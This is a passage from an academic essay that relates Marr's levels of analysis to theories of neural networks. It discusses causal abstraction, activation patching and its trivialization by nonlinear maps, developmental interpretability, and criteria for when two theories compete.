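Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that each level supplies information the other two lack. One of their examples is the neural integrator, a brainstem network that turns signals about how fast the eyes are moving into signals about eye position. Position is the mathematical integral of velocity, which explains why the network integrates instead of, say, multiplying. Facts about how components are organized add a different kind of information. In many cells, for example, two components that inhibit each other act as a switch, which turns on at a high level of input and turns off only at a much lower one. Biologists can work this out without knowing what the components are. Constraints therefore run in both directions, since the information available in the environment limits which algorithms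 can work, and the available parts limit which ones can be built.

Danks (2013), in *Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints*, would replace the levels altogether. He thinks Marr's scheme combines three commitments that can vary separately: which parts of a theory describe real representations and processes, how closely the theory is meant to approximate reality, and whether it claims that behavior is optimal. For example, two models of how people learn causes can have identical equations, though one describes how people should respond and the other only how they do respond. The purely descriptive model has no place in Marr's scheme because it gives neither a reason for the behavior nor a mechanism, and the as-if reading of a posterior has the same problem.

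Danks connects theories by the constraints they put on one another. Theory S "truth-constrains" theory T if someone who understood all the implications would rationally revise their belief in T when their belief in S changed. The theories don't have to be at different levels or even explain the same thing. For example, theories of causal learning and theories of causal concepts explain different abilities, but both depend on how people represent causes, so evidence for one can support the other. This account suits theories of training and theories of the trained network, which describe different systems. Danks (2018) adds in *Richer than reduction* that scientists use such constraints to discover new theories.

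Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, add levels between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. They start with the ideal solution to a problem, list the basic operations a mind might have and the resources each requires, and work out the best way to use those operations. They then compare the result with people's behavior and revise their assumptions.

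Suppose a person must bet on one of two outcomes with posterior probabilities of 70% and 30%. An ideal reasoner always bets on the more likely outcome and wins 70% of the time. A reasoner who can only draw samples from the posterior wins 58% of the time with one sample and about 61% by following the majority of three. If each sample costs 2% of the prize, one sample is the best choice, because two more would cost 4% and raise the chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. Griffiths and colleagues report that the best number of samples is close to one for a wide range of realistic costs. By the same reasoning, training a single network could be a sensible use of limited computing power, even though an ideal learner would average over many.

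Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, argues that people fall short of the ideal for many reasons besides limited capacity. The argument applies to networks too, since limited computing power can't explain why networks trained at different learning rates learn different rules after the same number of steps.

Love recommends starting from the algorithmic level, because a theory there has implications for both behavior and internal states. For decades, psychologists debated whether people sort things into categories by comparing them with remembered examples or with an abstract prototype. Models of both accounts fitted people's choices very well in a classic experiment. In 2013 Mack and colleagues compared the models' internal states with brain activity during that task and found that the model based on remembered examples matched better. This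 evidence about the implementation helped researchers choose between two algorithms that they could not separate using behavior alone.

### Four constraints and what would violate them

These accounts explain why levels constrain each other, but reconciling particular theories of neural networks requires constraints that experiments can test.

If a theorist says that a network computes a certain function, any algorithm proposed for the network must compute that function. Suppose one researcher claims that a network adds two-digit numbers, and another that it adds each column separately and never carries. Ordinary addition and the column procedure both give 88 for 71 + 17, but for 76 + 17 addition gives 93 and the column procedure gives 83. So the claims can't both be exactly right, and the network's answer to 76 + 17 shows which to reject. Danks uses the same sum to discuss approximation.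 If a person answers 83, a theorist can treat the answer as evidence against a theory of addition or dismiss it as a lapse that the theory was never meant to cover. Researchers should therefore state in advance which inputs a claim covers and how many errors it allows.

A theorist's predicted distribution over learned functions must match the distribution that training produces. Testing this usually requires many networks. If the posterior assigns the grass rule a probability of 60%, between about 50 and 70 of 100 separately trained networks should learn it. If 85 did, the prediction would be wrong. The predicted and actual distributions differed for the two-weight regression model with unequal learning rates and for Mingard's small convolutional networks.

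A theorist can correctly say that a system computes an ideal solution only if the system has the resources to compute it. Checking all 3 × 10³⁸ Boolean functions of seven inputs at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, but that rules out only one procedure. For a Gaussian process, a formula gives the exact posterior without listing any functions, and with 10,000 training examples it takes on the order of 10¹² arithmetic operations, which a computer can easily do. To show that a claim violates the constraint, a critic has to show that no available procedure fits within the system's limits. For example, a transformer with room for only one step of gradient descent can't reach the posterior mean by that method if one step leaves an error. The constraint doesn't apply to a theorist who claims only that the solution is ideal.

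If a theorist explains a solution by saying that it is the preferred one, training must be able to reach it. Danks complains that cognitive scientists often call a behavior optimal without showing that any pressure would push people towards it or keep them there. With a network, an experimenter can check both. To check whether training would stay at the solution, the experimenter starts it there and sees whether the weights leave, as they would if the sharpness were too high for the learning rate. To check whether training would reach the solution, the experimenter starts it from many random settings. If none of 300 runs gets there, we can be about 95% confident that the chance per run is below 1%. Sometimes we can prove whether a run will get there. In the toy network that adds its two weights, for example, a run from (2, 0) cannot reach the most probable pair, (1.5, 1.5).

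### Testing an algorithm by swapping internal states

A proposed algorithm also has to fit what happens inside the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats this fit as causal and describes both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

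Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into an experiment in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The researcher proposes an algorithm, guesses where the network stores each intermediate result, and tests the guess with interchange interventions, also called activation patching.

Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at a certain location, and then adds z. The experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replaces the activations at that location with those from a run on (4, 6, 9). If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 10, and the network should answer 13. Other hypotheses about the location predict other answers:

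| What the location supplies | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| x + z | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| y + z | 15 + 1 = 16 |
| x alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The finished total | 19 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

One successful swap is weak evidence, because some inputs don't distinguish between the possible partial sums. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). Each number rises by 3, so swapping any of the three partial sums should give 12. Their full test requires the right answer for every ordered pair of inputs, and there are a million such pairs when the numbers run from 0 to 9.

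Real networks seldom match a proposed algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely an algorithm fits a network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the measure to GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It tests each layer against five possibilities: the numbers are still separate, one of the three possible pairs has been summed, or all three numbers have been summed. The paper uses this case to illustrate algorithms that describe a network only partly.

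Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a harder task, in which a network takes two sentences containing words like "every" and "no" and classifies one as following from the other, contradicting it, or neither. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, and an LSTM got 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed a tree-shaped logical procedure for comparing the sentences phrase by phrase, but the researchers found no such structure in the LSTM. A probe would have given weaker evidence, because it can find information in activations that the network never uses.

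### Can every algorithm pass?

The test depends on how the experimenter matches the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. A variable may correspond to a pattern spread over many units, so researchers usually transform the activations with an alignment map before they swap anything. Most use linear maps, which only form weighted sums of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

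Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved under fairly weak assumptions that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A complex enough map can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's next step, and produce replacement activations that lead to the required answer. In that case, the experimenter credits the network with computation done by the map.

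Experiments on language models with random weights confirmed that nonlinear maps can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't carry out. These untrained models can't complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", yet with nonlinear maps they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on this task. If experimenters allowed such maps, every circuit diagram would be compatible with every network, and a claim at the algorithmic level would not constrain claims at the implementation level, or vice versa.

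Philosophers faced a similar problem decades earlier. Some had proposed that a physical system runs a program whenever its states can be mapped onto the program's states, and critics argued that this made it trivial to claim that a system runs a program. Allowing only linear maps avoids Sutter and colleagues' result, but networks seem to encode some information nonlinearly, so a linear test may miss algorithms they use.

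Allowing only linear maps doesn't rule out every doubtful match either. Suppose a layer of the addition network holds both x + y and the finished total, and later layers use only the total. Subtracting x + y from the total gives z, so a linear map can redescribe the layer as holding x + y and z. If the experimenter replaces x + y in this description and keeps z fixed, the total changes as it would in the two-step algorithm, even though the network has already finished adding and no longer uses x + y. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a similar translation between two logic circuits.

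They argue that such issues are best explored in terms of generalization and prediction. For the addition network, an experimenter could fit the map using small numbers and test whether it predicts the effects of swaps with larger ones. The experimenter could also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If it fits equally well, the match is not evidence about what the trained network learned. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so comparing trained and untrained networks can be informative even though perfect accuracy alone is not.

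In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behavior, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal test on the same network. Restricting the maps may therefore still leave more than one explanation.

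Some of these explanations may not be rivals, since a coarse and a detailed description of the same procedure can both pass the tests. For those that are rivals, Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. Larger tasks have more inputs, and so allow more swaps that could distinguish two algorithms, but they also allow more candidate algorithms. Until further tests distinguish the surviving algorithms, a researcher can safely rely only on the predictions they all share.

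### Following several levels through training

Interchange interventions compare an algorithm with a network at one point in training. Hoogland and colleagues (2024), including Murfet, instead followed small language models through training by estimating the learning coefficient, λ. Changes in λ coincided with changes in the models' behavior and in their circuits, such as the formation of induction heads. Murfet and colleagues cite this work as an example of developmental interpretability.

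Estimating λ requires the weights, the data and the loss, but no hypothesis about a circuit. A change in λ can therefore suggest when to look for a new circuit, but not what the circuit does. This use would be in doubt if important circuits often formed without a change in λ, or if λ often changed when nothing else did. Observing that λ and a circuit change at the same time is also weaker evidence than intervening. It would help to know whether λ marks the stages of learning better than simpler measurements, such as the overall size of the weights.

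### Do two theories compete?

Assigning theories to levels doesn't settle whether they compete, but three questions can:

1. Do they describe the same system? The answer must specify the learning process or the trained network, along with the architecture, the data and the training settings.
2. Do they explain the same thing? One theory might explain which rule a network learns and another how long it takes to learn it.
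3. Do they make incompatible predictions? Different mathematics isn't enough. As Danks points out, a Bayesian model of causal learning and one based on strengthening associations describe different representations and processes, yet both can be correct if one describes the ideal solution and the other the mechanism.

If the answer to all three is yes, the theories compete, whatever their levels. Some of the theories of modular addition and image classification give clear results:

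| Theories | Same system? | Same thing explained? | Incompatible predictions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's circuit for addition; Kumar's account of delayed learning | No | No | None known | Complementary |
| The clock and the pizza, for one transformer | Yes | Yes, how it adds | Yes, about how scores depend on the difference between the inputs | Rivals |
| The clock and McCracken's abstract algorithm, for one transformer | Yes | Yes, in different detail | No | Compatible |
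| The Gaussian process posterior and an account of gradient descent, for small networks on CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes, which photographs they mislabel | Yes | Rivals |

Theories at different levels can constrain each other even when they don't compete. For example, if a network has a circuit that detects ears, that counts against a Bayesian theory of training under which the network was very unlikely to learn a rule based on ears.

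The hardest cases are those where nobody can yet work out what a theory predicts. For example, a Bayesian theorist could replace the Gaussian process in the last row with the posterior of a network of ordinary width. Researchers can't yet sample that posterior well, so nobody knows whether the theory would still compete with the account of gradient descent.
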